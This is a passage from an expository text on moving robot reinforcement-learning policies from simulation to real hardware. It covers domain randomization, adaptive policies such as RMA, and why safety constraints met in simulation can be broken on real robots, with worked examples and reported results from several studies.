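2. Run the current policy in that simulator without giving it the parameters, and record its observations, actions and rewards.
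3. Do the same with fresh draws in many other simulators, often thousands at once.
4. Adjust the network so that actions that led to higher returns than expected become more likely.
5. Start again with the updated policy.

For policies that use cameras, engineers also vary textures, lighting, colours and the position of the camera.

The width of the ranges matters a great deal, and the earlier braking example shows why. Suppose a table leg behind the sofa comes into view only when the robot is 15 centimetres away. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the policy be a single number, the speed v at which the robot walks. The robot stops in time if

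v·t + v² / (2μg) ≤ 0.15 metres

where t is the braking delay and μ the friction coefficient. The crossing is 5 metres long. A robot that touches nothing earns 100 points minus 1 for every second of walking, and one that touches the table leg earns nothing. In reality μ is 0.3 and t is 0.1 seconds, so the best possible speed is 0.69 metres per second, for 92.8 points. The engineers don't know this, and try three pairs of ranges.

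| Friction in training | Delay in training | Speed with the highest expected return | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.02 s | 1.12 m/s | touches the table leg, 0 points |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.15 s | 0.55 m/s | crosses in 9.1 s, 90.9 points |
| 0.05 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.3 s | 0.34 m/s | crosses in 14.7 s, 85.3 points |

The narrow ranges leave out the real floor. The policy trained on them earns about 95 points in training, more than either of the other policies, but fails on the robot. The widest ranges include the real floor, but also floors as slippery as ice combined with very slow brakes. The resulting policy is overly cautious and walks at half the speed that the real floor allows.

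Even this cautious policy touches the table leg in about 2 per cent of its training simulators. Avoiding contact in all of them would require a speed of 0.26 metres per second, which would lose more points on the good floors than it would gain on the bad ones. Maximising expected return therefore permits some contact in exchange for a higher average score, which is why researchers concerned with safety have developed more pessimistic objectives.

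Da and colleagues write that heavy randomization can also destabilize training until the policy stops improving. The usual remedy is a curriculum, which starts with small variations and increases them as the policy gets better.

Adversarial training replaces random disturbances with deliberate ones. In a method by Pinto and colleagues, a second policy learns to apply forces that destabilize the robot, while the robot's policy learns to withstand them. This finds weaknesses that random disturbances might miss. But with unlimited force, the second policy could knock over any robot, so engineers must cap its forces, and choosing the cap raises the same problem as choosing the width of a randomization range.

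### The Rubik's Cube hand

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) tested the limits of randomization in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, training a policy for a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation. An ordinary solving program worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out without dropping the cube.

Automatic domain randomization sets the ranges of the simulator's parameters during training. It begins with a single simulator calibrated to the real hand. From time to time the algorithm fixes one parameter at the edge of its range, draws the others at random, and measures how well the policy does. After enough such runs, it moves that edge outwards if the average performance is above an upper threshold, or back in if the average is below a lower one.

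The team first compared policies on an easier task, turning a block to one target orientation after another. They counted successes in a row, up to 50, in 500 simulated trials and ten real ones.

| Ranges used in training | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set manually | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
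| Automatic, extra large | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, widest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the manual ranges and the large automatic ones, because those two policies trained for the same time with the same settings. They did about equally well in simulation, but the one trained with automatic ranges had roughly five times as many successes on the hand. In the rest of the trend, the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, and the last two used more computing power, so range width may not explain the whole improvement.

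In an earlier project, a policy trained with the manual ranges averaged 18.8 successes. When the team reran that policy after modifying the hand, it averaged only 4.0. The team presumes that changes to the hardware and the simulation caused the drop, which would mean the manual ranges no longer suited the robot.

Training for the Rubik's Cube took several months and about 13,000 years of simulated experience. A full scramble required 43 successful moves in a row. In ten trials, the best policy completed half of these moves six times and all of them twice. In these trials, sensors in the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the system had to estimate the angles from camera images, it reached the halfway point twice and never finished.

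Randomization mattered most for vision. A network trained on images without randomization misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees in reality. With randomization, the error rose to 6.5 degrees in simulation but fell to 7.8 degrees in reality, which made the network usable on the robot.

Akkaya and colleagues also reduced the reality gap directly by adding tendons to the simulated fingers and fitting the joints to recordings, which they report improved performance significantly. They calibrated the cube only roughly and relied on randomization for the rest.

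### Policies that adapt as they run

The cautious robot in the braking example walks slowly everywhere because it uses the same speed on every floor. If its policy could tell good floors from bad ones, it would need to walk slowly only on the bad ones.

The Rubik's Cube policy had learned something of this kind. Its network had a memory, and in simulation the hand took about 5.6 seconds to turn the whole cube over the first time but about 4 seconds per turn after several turns. When the researchers erased the memory halfway through a trial, the hand slowed down again. A separate network could predict from the memory's contents, with more than 80 per cent accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, although nobody had trained the policy to store this information.

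Other methods deliberately train policies to adapt by using privileged information, facts that a simulator can supply but a real robot can't measure. In teacher-student training, a teacher policy learns with access to the exact friction, load and contact forces. A student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from the robot's ordinary sensor readings, and engineers deploy only the student.

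Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed a well-known variant, Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*), for the A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms. They trained it in two phases. In the first, an encoder network compresses 17 properties of the simulation, such as friction, payload and motor strength, into a vector z of eight numbers. A base policy learns to walk using z, the robot's own state and its previous action. The encoder and the policy learn together, so z comes to hold information that is useful for walking.

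The real robot has no access to those 17 facts. In the second phase, an adaptation network therefore learns to estimate z from the last half-second of the robot's states and actions, by minimizing

‖ ẑ − z ‖²

where ẑ is its estimate. This is possible because a heavy load or a slippery floor changes how the legs respond to a command. During this phase the simulated robot walks using the estimates, including the bad early ones, so that the training data contain stumbles as well as smooth walking. On the real robot, the adaptation network updates its estimate about ten times a second and the base policy issues commands a hundred times a second.

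Kumar and colleagues ran the policy on the A1 robot with no further training. In their trials it never failed on sand, mud, tall grass or hiking trails. It crossed piles of cement or pebbles in 80 per cent of attempts and walked down steps in 70 per cent. The simulated training had included uneven ground but no stairs, vegetation or sinking surfaces, so the policy coped with conditions very different from those it was trained on.

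The researchers stress that the estimate need not be physically correct as long as it leads to the right action. If a heavier load and a weaker motor call for the same response, the network doesn't need to distinguish them. The network can detect only conditions that affect the robot's recent motion. For example, after gentle walking, it may not detect a slippery floor until the robot brakes hard.

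Errors in estimating z are a further problem, because the base policy was trained with the correct z. These errors are more likely to make a two-legged robot fall than a four-legged one, because two-legged robots are less stable. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2022) added a third phase that fine-tunes the base policy in simulation using the imperfect estimates. The policy then walked on Cassie, a two-legged robot, without further training.

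### Humanoids, manipulation and mixed data

The humanoid research that Aljalbout and colleagues review in their 2026 survey builds on these methods. In 2024, for example, Radosavovic and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk by combining imitation of a teacher with reinforcement learning, which also scores the student on the results of its own actions. They combined the two because imitation alone fails when the teacher acts on information that the student can't obtain. In the braking example, a teacher that knew which floor it was on would walk at 1.33 metres per second with good grip and no delay, and at 0.69 on the real floor. A student that could not tell the two apart would learn to walk at the average, about 1 metre per second, and would hit the table leg on the real floor.

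Many teams try to keep a humanoid's commands smooth by subtracting from the reward when the commands change abruptly. The survey cites work on drones and humanoids in which building smoothness into the training loss worked better than such penalties.

Manipulation relies more on contact and vision. Zero-shot transfer is also possible there, as with the KUKA arm, but the arm's trouble with the tilted drawer shows that even a small difference can matter.

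Many manipulation researchers now train on simulated and real data together, which they call co-training. This suits large models that learn from recorded demonstrations, such as vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot commands. The training loss is a weighted sum:

L = α · L_real + (1 − α) · L_sim

L_real and L_sim measure how far the model's commands are from those in the real and the simulated demonstrations, and α sets their relative weight. Suppose a team has 100 real demonstrations and 9,900 simulated ones. If every demonstration counts equally, the real ones make up 1 per cent of the training. With α = 0.5 they make up half, and each real demonstration counts 99 times as much as a simulated one. The simulated demonstrations add variety, while the real ones train the model on what the robot's cameras record and how physical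 objects respond.

A survey by Aljalbout and colleagues cites several studies in which co-training on simulated and real data helped. Torne and colleagues (2024) rebuilt real scenes in a simulator and trained a camera-based policy on a mixture of simulated practice and real demonstrations, which worked better than simulation alone. Maddukuri and colleagues also found co-training effective for camera-based manipulation, and other groups have reported benefits for large robot models. The survey gives no figures for these gains, so it supports the claim that real data help but doesn't show how much they help or what ratio of real to simulated data is best. Another method, by Niu and colleagues, relies less on simulated experience wherever the simulator disagrees strongly with real measurements.

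Researchers do not yet know whether simulation can supply data on the scale that large models need. Programs can now generate many simulated demonstrations from a few real ones, but the simulated ones are useful only if the sim-to-real gap is small. If every new scene needs careful calibration, that work could limit how much data a team can produce.

### Is more accurate physics always better?

Aljalbout and colleagues question whether better simulators will make randomization and adaptation unnecessary, arguing that a less accurate model can give a better controller. In one finding they cite, a learned model that was most accurate around high-scoring behaviour gave better control than a uniformly accurate model. In another, Guzman and colleagues adjusted the physical parameters of a simulator that a controller used for planning. Choosing the parameters that produced the best control worked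 better than choosing the ones most likely to be true.

In the braking example, a less accurate simulator can produce a better policy. Suppose the delay is 0.1 seconds and the friction coefficient varies evenly across the floor from 0.28 to 0.32. The most accurate single value is the average, 0.3. A policy trained with that value walks at 0.69 metres per second, which leaves no margin, so the robot hits the table leg half the time, whenever friction is below average. Its expected return is about 46 points. A simulator with friction set to 0.28 is wrong nearly everywhere, but its policy walks at 0.67 metres per second, always stops in time and earns 92.6 points.

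The false value helps because it allows for variation that the average hides. Training across the full range from 0.28 to 0.32 leads to the same speed, so a more accurate description of the floor would have worked equally well. The example is therefore a reason to avoid relying on a single best estimate, rather than a reason to make the simulation less accurate.

Both of the survey's findings concern controllers that use a model to plan while the robot is running. They don't directly show what happens when a policy is trained beforehand in an inaccurate simulator, and the survey leaves open how best to learn from a simulator with incorrect parameters.

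The experiments with ANYmal and the ball-throwing drone show that some simulation inaccuracies greatly reduce performance on hardware. In other cases, a rough simulation of the physics was enough. The A1 walked over ground that its simulator could not represent, and the robot hand handled a cube whose simulated model had barely been calibrated, though it seldom finished the puzzle.

These cases differ in how well the policy can correct for the error. A robot that detects its foot slipping can adjust its next step, so an approximate friction value may be good enough. A drone can't steer a ball it has already released, and a late correction can make an unstable robot less stable. Simulation accuracy therefore matters most for motor response, delay and any movement the robot can't undo.

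## Why can a policy that is safe in simulation be unsafe on the robot?

A reality gap that barely affects performance can still make a policy much less safe on the robot than in simulation, because a robot can't undo a safety violation. A robot that walks a little slowly on a real floor scores slightly lower, but one that walks into a person has failed, however well it walks afterwards.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows this on hardware. The team used domain randomization to train policies under a cost budget for a remote-controlled race car and for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The policies kept to the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both robots, in five trials with the car and ten with the Go1. The team also trained policies that treated the simulator's predictions more pessimistically. On the Go1, both kinds of policy lost about the same amount of reward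 when moved to hardware, but only the pessimistic ones stayed within the budget.

### Small errors accumulate

Small differences between simulated and real steps can add up over a run. One way to measure the difference at each step is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and its probability on the real robot. If a step has a 1 per cent chance of a slip in the simulator and a 1.1 per cent chance on the real floor, and everything else is equal, the distance is 0.001. Let e be the largest such distance over all states and actions, with sensor readings counted as part of the state.

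Over a run of T steps, the failure rates in simulation and reality can then differ by at most T times e. To see why, imagine a simulated and a real robot that start in the same state and run the same policy with the same random choices. It is always possible to pair the outcomes of two distributions so that they coincide with probability 1 minus their total variation distance. With this pairing, two robots in the same state take the same action and reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. They stay together for the whole run with probability at least (1 − e)ᵀ. While they are together, either both fail or neither does, so only runs in which they separate can contribute to the safety gap:

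| V(π, M_real) − V(π, M_sim) | ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ ≤ T·e

For a crossing of 200 steps with e = 0.001, T·e is 0.2. If a policy fails in 0.1 per cent of simulated crossings, the bound guarantees only that it fails in less than 20.1 per cent of real ones. The more exact middle expression lowers this to 18.2 per cent.

The same reasoning is much more useful for bounding performance. If returns lie between 0 and 100, the expected return can fall by at most about 18 points, so a policy that averages 95 points in simulation will average at least 76 on the robot. That loss may be acceptable for many tasks, but a collision in almost one in five crossings would be unacceptable.

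The bound describes a worst case, in which every difference between the simulator and the world causes a failure. For example, if a loose cable that the simulator lacks tripped the real robot once in a thousand steps, about 18 per cent of crossings would end in a fall. With the same value of e, the failure rate may hardly change if the difference is only that a foot lands slightly to the left and the policy corrects this at the next step.

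Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the simulator always places the foot exactly 1 millimetre from where it really lands, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and the bound is useless. For this reason, the bound that As and colleagues derive uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. But their bound assumes that the expected future cost changes only gradually from one state to the next. Near the edge of a staircase, a few centimetres can change that cost a great deal, which makes the bound much looser.

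Errors accumulate in discounted costs too. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a bound based on work by Kearns and Singh in 2002:

| C_real − C_sim | ≤ c_max / (1 − γ) · ( e₀ + γ·e / (1 − γ) )

In this formula, C is a policy's expected discounted cost, c_max is the highest possible cost of one step, and e₀ is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of starting states. The distance e is an average over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in simulation. With c_max = 1, γ = 0.99, e₀ = 0 and e = 0.001, the total cost cannot exceed 100, and the simulated and real costs can differ by up to 9.9.

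### Training uses up the allowed cost

Constrained training gives a policy no reward for staying well below its safety limit. Walking faster or cutting a corner earns reward, so the policy with the highest return usually lies at or near the limit. Many algorithms subtract a weighted penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward. They raise the weight when the policy exceeds the limit and lower it when the policy is below the limit, which moves the policy towards the limit from either side.

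Suppose the budget is 25 and the trained policy has a cost of 24.5 in simulation. If real costs are 10 per cent higher, its cost on the robot is 26.95, which is over budget. A policy with a simulated cost of 20 would have a real cost of 22 and stay within budget, but training would not select it if it earned less reward. To allow for the 10 per cent error, the engineers would need to train with a budget of about 22.7.

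A small example by As and colleagues proves that an arbitrarily small simulator error can make a policy that meets its cost budget in simulation exceed it in reality. A system makes one choice and then stays forever in one of two states. The first state brings 1 point of reward and 1 unit of cost at every step, and the second brings neither. In every simulator, a bold action leads to the first state with probability ½ + ε, and a cautious action does so with probability ½. In reality, both probabilities are higher by ε. The budget equals the simulated cost of the bold action, so training chooses that action because it earns more reward. Its real cost is then over budget for every ε above zero, whereas the cautious action would have met the budget exactly. The excess shrinks with ε, and is only about 2 per cent of the budget when ε = 0.01.

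A drone policy in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues, 2026) shows the same tendency. The drone flew between vertical cylinders, and training limited a cost that rises as the drone approaches an obstacle. The policy reached its target in all 10,240 simulated test flights, and in 95 per cent of them the drone's centre stayed at least 1.8 centimetres from every cylinder. A second policy was trained with a fixed penalty, so it had no limit to use up. It also always reached the target, but stayed at least 66.5 centimetres away in 95 per cent of flights. The constrained policy scored 31 per cent better on speed control and smoothness, but left almost no clearance for error.

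### Selection favours hidden risks

Engineers often train many policies, with different settings and random starting points, and keep the one that does best in simulation. Suppose they have 1,000 candidates, of which 990 touch something in 1 per cent of crossings, both in simulation and in reality. The other ten touch something in 10 per cent of real crossings but never in simulation, because the simulated people always step aside. If the engineers keep the policy with the lowest contact rate in simulation, they will always pick one of these ten, even though the ten make up only 1 per cent of the candidates.

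A cost budget does not prevent this. Fast, risky policies tend to earn high returns. The budget excludes those whose risk the simulator estimates correctly but admits those whose risk the simulator underestimates, so choosing the remaining policy with the highest return favours policies that are riskier than they appear in simulation. Reinforcement learning makes a similar selection with every update, and As and colleagues warn that a learned policy may often visit regions where the simulator underestimates the cost.

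Chance can produce a similar result even in a perfect simulator. Suppose all 1,000 candidates touch something in 0.5 per cent of crossings, and the engineers run each one 1,000 times. About seven candidates will have no contacts. Testing those seven on new simulated crossings will show that they were lucky, but it won't expose an error in the simulator, because the new crossings contain the same error.

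### Averages can hide the worst cases

Domain randomization, in its usual form, limits safety violations only on average across the training simulators. Suppose there are 100 equally likely simulators and the safety limit allows contact in 1 per cent of crossings. A policy meets this limit even if it touches something in half of its crossings in the two simulators with the most slippery floors, as long as it touches nothing in the other 98. If the real floor resembles those two, the robot will touch something in half of its crossings.

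Averages over many runs in one environment can also mislead. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated wheeled robot to drive between cylindrical obstacles. The robot received a penalty of 1 for each step within 50 centimetres of an obstacle, and coming within 40 centimetres counted as a collision and ended the run. Among the constrained methods they compared, RCPO, which limits the average penalty, had the lowest average, 1.17 per run, but collided in 4.0 per cent of runs. Their own method, VIA, averaged 1.52 but collided in only 1.7 per cent.

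The way costs add up may partly explain this reversal. A robot that drives straight into an obstacle incurs no further cost after the run ends, while one that passes slowly at a distance of 45 centimetres incurs cost at every step.

VIA limits the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst runs:

CVaR_α(C) = min over u of { u + E[ max(C − u, 0) ] / (1 − α) }

C is the cost of a run and u is a threshold. With α = 0.9, CVaR is the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. When He and colleagues set α to 0.1, which averages over the worst 90 per cent of runs, the collision rate rose from 1.7 to 12 per cent. This difference of about 10 percentage points is stronger evidence than the comparison with RCPO, because it is larger than the 4 to 5 points by which collision rates typically varied between training runs.

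### Some safety signals exist only in simulation

In simulation, both the reward and the cost of a step can depend on exact distances and contacts that the robot's sensors don't measure. The policy must therefore predict contacts from camera images, and it can learn to rely on visual cues that work only in simulation. For example, if all the simulated table legs are dark, the policy may learn to avoid dark vertical shapes, and the robot may then walk into a white leg.

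The missing signal also makes mistakes harder to notice. When a real robot's leg presses lightly against the sofa, its sensors may not register the contact, in which case the engineers can't count the violation automatically or use it for further training.

Using exact simulator signals in training does not always cause problems. In another test, As and colleagues trained a policy to balance a pole on a moving cart from small greyscale images alone. They calculated part of the training cost from the exact simulated state, which the policy never received. The policy still kept to its cost limit in a second simulated environment with different dynamics. But the images showed the cart and the pole, so they contained most of the information needed for safety, whereas a walking robot's camera does not show what is hidden behind furniture.

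### Hazards that nobody modelled

A policy can't learn to avoid something that the simulator lacks. If the simulated room has an open doorway where the real one has a glass door, the robot receives no penalty in training for walking through it. If this is the shortest route, training favours it. Domain randomization does not add the missing door, and a million simulated crossings without a collision are no evidence that the real doorway is safe.

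The accumulation bounds do not help much here because the simulated robot walks on at the glass door and the real one stops, so the total variation distance for that step is 1, the maximum. The formula used by Tangri and Calliess also assumes that the same state and action have the same cost in both environments, so it does not cover a hazard that is missing from the simulated costs.

### Tests on a wheeled robot

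He and colleagues then tested VIA on hardware. They had trained the policy on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in a 10-by-10-metre arena. They ran 500 real trials on a different wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal, in a laboratory that matched the simulated layout.

| Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
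| Safety rate, all runs | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate, successful runs | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Safety rate, runs with a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

The collision rate rose almost fivefold on the real robot, a safety gap of 6.3 percentage points. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the policy keeps its safety margins there, because the safety rate was nearly unchanged.

The two results are compatible because the safety rate measures the share of visited states that counted as safe, not how often the robot collided. For each state the robot visited, the researchers calculated the range of commands the policy could give if its inputs were slightly wrong. They took nine commands from this range and simulated the robot's motion under each for one control step. The state counted as safe if none of the nine led to a collision.

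This check uses an idealized model of the robot's motion, so its simulated step leaves out the delays in the real motors that the researchers name as one cause of the lower success rate. The safety rate is also an average over states, and even in the real runs with a collision, 91.0 per cent of states passed the check. If all runs were about equally long, a rate of 91.0 per cent in 8 per cent of runs and 99.9 per cent in the rest would give the reported overall rate of 99.2 per cent. The researchers note that their check does not formally prove that a whole run is safe.

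The Jackal results are therefore weak evidence that safety transferred, even though the real layout matched the simulated one. They also give only a rough estimate of how much safety was lost. The simulated collision rate comes from ten pairs of start and goal positions and five training runs, so part of the increase in the rate could be due to chance.

### Tests on a drone

Tan and colleagues ran their constrained drone policy in a second simulator, Gazebo, with PX4, the flight-control software their real drone also runs. They measured incursions, meaning how far the drone's centre entered an obstacle. They then flew about a tenth of the same test cases on the real drone.

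| Measure | Training simulator | Gazebo with PX4 | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-tracking cost | 0.068 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| Obstacle cost | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Mean deepest incursion | 0.1 mm | 18.8 mm | none |

When the policy moved from its training simulator to Gazebo, the speed-tracking cost rose by only 13 per cent, but the mean deepest incursion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres. In the worst of the 100 Gazebo flights, the drone's centre went 97.1 millimetres into an obstacle. The policy had no spare clearance even in its training simulator, where its obstacle cost in these test cases was 0.67, well above the training limit of 0.35.

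However, the incursions were small compared with the difference between the flight paths, typically 37 centimetres. The policy receives the obstacles' positions and steers relative to them, so a path can shift without bringing the drone closer to an obstacle. The worst-case bound does not account for this kind of correction.

The real test flights had no incursions, but there were only about ten, too few to establish a low violation rate. The team also flew a harder circuit of 12 legs around four obstacles, with passages as narrow as 1.01 metres. The drone reached all 12 targets, but on one leg its centre went up to 8 centimetres into an obstacle.

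These flights tested motion and control, but not vision. A motion-capture system helped locate the drone, and the policy received the obstacles' positions and sizes directly. The obstacles were virtual cylinders, represented by physical objects. Because the team measured clearance from the drone's centre, a clearance of 1.8 centimetres would put the rotors inside the obstacle, unless the virtual cylinder was wide enough to allow for the drone's size.

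*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that another constrained policy, trained only in simulation, flew a small Crazyflie drone between waypoints without a collision. The paper's theory says that, with high probability, constraint violations during training are at most a bias plus a sampling error that shrinks with more training runs. But adding simulated runs does not reduce the sim-to-real gap.

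### When does a safety margin transfer?

Engineers can leave room for error by training with a stricter limit than the real one. Tangri and Calliess show what this guarantees:

ℓ − C_real ≥ (ℓ − ℓ_sim) − gap

Here ℓ is the real cost limit, ℓ_sim is the stricter limit that the policy meets in simulation, and the gap is their bound on how much the simulated and real costs can differ. The policy is certain to be safe if the margin, ℓ − ℓ_sim, is at least as large as the gap. With a real limit of 25 and the gap of 9.9 calculated earlier, ℓ_sim could be at most 15.1. A smaller margin will often be enough, because the bound is a worst case. But engineers rarely know e, so they can't calculate the margin they need.

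A margin can also be a distance, which Tan and colleagues propose adding by enlarging the obstacles during training. If training treats every obstacle as 10 centimetres wider on each side, the policy may still fly the drone close to the enlarged edge, but that edge is 10 centimetres from the true one. The deepest incursion in Gazebo was 9.7 centimetres, so if the new policy strayed no further than the old one, the drone's centre would stay outside the true obstacles. The margin would also have to include the drone's radius, and a later flight could still stray further.

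The Jackal policy was also trained with a 10-centimetre safety margin, since it incurred costs within 50 centimetres of an obstacle but a collision counted only at 40. It still collided in 8 per cent of the real trials.

A wide clearance in one environment is weak evidence of safety in another. Tan and colleagues also tested both drone policies in a simulated room with eight obstacles instead of four and gaps as narrow as 50 centimetres. In the familiar layouts, the fixed-penalty policy had kept at least 66.5 centimetres away in 95 per cent of flights. It could not keep that distance in a 50-centimetre gap, where the drone's centre is at most 25 centimetres from the nearer obstacle. In the new room, it reached the target in only 58.3 per cent of flights, and in the worst 5 per cent the drone's centre went at least 38.3 centimetres into an obstacle. The constrained policy reached the target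 in 99.0 per cent of flights, and in its worst 5 per cent the drone's centre went at least 19.2 centimetres into an obstacle.

The margin needed also depends on whether the policy corrects its errors. The step-counting robot would need twice the margin for a walk twice as long. If a policy corrects drift along the way, the margin has to cover only the error that builds up before a correction takes effect, regardless of the distance walked. That error can grow with speed. In the braking example, doubling the speed would double the distance the robot covers during the delay. A margin that is enough at walking pace can therefore be too small at a higher speed.

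## Can training in simulation make a safety constraint hold on the robot?

The simplest way to train for safety is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every unsafe event:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − w·c(s, a)

Here c is the cost of a step, for example 1 for a contact, and w is a weight that engineers set by hand. In the furnished room, the shortcut that grazes the table gains the robot 6 points, so a weight of 7 makes the shortcut not worth taking. In a larger room where the shortcut gains 12 points, the same weight is too low. A weight can also be too high. If even a careful crossing has a 5 per cent chance of a contact, the robot gets the highest return by staying at the first door whenever the weight is above about 1,900. The right weight depends on the rewards, the room and how often accidents happen, so engineers have to find it again whenever one of these changes.

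In *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024) used such penalties to train a UR5 robot arm to grasp a cube. After trying various values, they set the penalty at 5 points for a collision with the work area, 0.5 for hitting an obstacle or moving a joint too fast, and 0.01 for bumping the cube. In simulation, this policy broke the speed limit about as often as one trained without the safety penalties. In about 20 tests per task on a real arm, it broke the limit far more often than the other policy, 1.05 times per run against 0.20, or 2.05 against 0.26 when an obstacle was in the way. The penalties did reduce collisions with the obstacle, from 0.32 to 0.05 per run. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the simulator's contact calculations distorted forces and speeds.

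### From a weight to a budget

A constrained Markov decision process replaces the weight with a budget d, which has a meaning outside the scoring rule, such as one contact in a hundred crossings. The training algorithm then looks for the weight itself:

w ← max(0, w + k·(C − d))

C is the current policy's expected cost and k is a small step size. With k = 0.05, an expected cost of 35, and a budget of 25, the weight rises by 0.5 at each update. Other algorithms use no weight and instead reduce the cost whenever the policy is over budget and increase the reward otherwise.

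The starting weight still needs some tuning. *SafeDojo* (2026), a training method for robot arms, adjusts its weight in this way, but its results depended on the starting value. On one simulated task, the arm finished without a collision in 38 per cent of runs when the weight started at 0.1, 58 per cent at 0.2 and 26 per cent at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time to correct a poor starting value.

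The larger problem remains that the budget limits only the cost in simulation.

### A budget for every simulator

A robust constrained problem demands that the policy stay within budget in every simulator of an uncertainty set U:

maximize J(π, M₀) subject to C(π, M_λ) ≤ d for every λ in U

M₀ is the engineers' best single simulator, and M_λ is the simulator with parameters λ. Here a policy must stay within the cost budget in every simulator in U, whereas ordinary domain randomization limits only the average cost. So if one of the simulators in U matches the real robot, the policy's real cost is within budget too.

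The main objection to this approach, and to every method in this section that offers a guarantee, is that the guarantee covers only the variation engineers put into the set of simulators, and widening the set lowers performance. The earlier braking example shows both effects. On the real floor, with a friction coefficient of 0.3 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the best speed is 0.69 metres per second, which scores 92.8 points. Suppose the robot must now stop in time in every simulator in the set.

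| Friction in the set | Delay in the set | Highest speed allowed | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.02 s | 1.12 m/s | touches the table leg, 0 points |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.15 s | 0.53 m/s | 90.5 points |
| 0.05 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.3 s | 0.26 m/s | 81.0 points |

The first policy satisfies its constraint in every simulator but still fails on the robot, because the set of simulated floors doesn't include the real one. The last policy is safe but takes more than twice as long as necessary.

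In this example the worst simulator is obviously the one with the lowest friction and the longest delay, but for a walking robot it is harder to identify. Ten uncertain parameters with five values each give almost 10 million simulators, and the worst one can change whenever the policy changes, so training has to search for it repeatedly. The problem is harder still when engineers also want the best worst-case reward, because the simulator with the highest cost may not be the one with the lowest reward. For example, a slippery floor may cause the most contacts, while weak motors slow the robot the most. According to As and colleagues, an algorithm by Kitamura and colleagues has guarantees for both safety and optimality, but robust methods of this kind usually require engineers to change their training software substantially, which has limited their use.

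### SPiDR: disagreement as a cost

As and colleagues designed SPiDR, short for Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization, to avoid the search for the worst simulator. It is the method behind the pessimistic policies that stayed within budget on the race car and the Go1. The starting point is a bound on the real cost:

C_real ≤ E[ C(π, M_λ) ] + γL / (1 − γ) · E[ W_λ(s, a) ]

The first term is the average cost across the randomized simulators. W_λ(s, a) is the Wasserstein distance between the next state in simulator λ and the next state on the real robot, and L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. If training adds the second term to the cost, a policy that stays within the budget in simulation also stays within it on the robot.

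Nobody can calculate W_λ without data from the robot. SPiDR therefore replaces it with something that engineers can measure in simulation, the disagreement among the simulators themselves:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + κ·v(s, a)

Here v is the variance of the simulators' predictions of the next state, summed over all the state's coordinates, and κ is a weight that sets the degree of pessimism. At each training step, the algorithm does the following:

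1. The policy picks an action in its own randomized simulator.
2. The algorithm gives the same state and action to n other randomized simulators, which each compute one step.
3. It calculates v from their n predictions and adds κ·v to the cost of the step.
4. The run continues from the next state in the policy's own simulator.

Any algorithm for constrained problems can then train on the increased costs.

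In a simple example, the action is a 10-centimetre step and three simulators have different floors. They predict that the robot moves forward 10, 8 and 6 centimetres, and sideways by 1, 0 and −1. The forward variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67 and the sideways variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, so v = 3.33. The robot touches nothing in any of the three simulators, so c = 0, but with κ = 0.03 the step still has a cost of 0.1. Twenty such steps have a total cost of 2, which exceeds a budget of 1, so the policy is unacceptable even though no simulated crossing includes a contact. A shorter step that moves the robot forward 5, 4.8 and 4.6 centimetres, with no sideways movement, has a cost of only 0.0008, so training favours short steps where the floor is uncertain.

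If all three simulators predicted that the robot would move 10 centimetres and it actually moved 6, their disagreement, v, would be zero and the step would receive no extra penalty. This disagreement reflects only the uncertainty that engineers have built into the simulators.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem holds if the added cost is at least as large as the unknown term in the bound. To show that κ·v can be large enough, As and colleagues make further assumptions:

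- The expected future cost changes only gradually from one state to the next, and the set of states is bounded.
- The real robot's behaviour is within a distance ε of the average randomized simulator, and so is that of each individual simulator.
- The simulators always disagree by at least some minimum amount.

They then prove that, with high probability,

W_λ(s, a) ≤ C₁·v(s, a) + C₂·ε + sampling error

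for every simulator. The sampling error shrinks as n grows, but C₂·ε does not. Since v never falls to zero under these assumptions, a large enough κ can cover this term as well. The difficulty is that ε describes the real robot, so simulation alone cannot show how large κ has to be. The constants also depend on the number of possible states, which makes the theorem a justification for the design rather than a formula for choosing κ on a robot with continuous joint angles.

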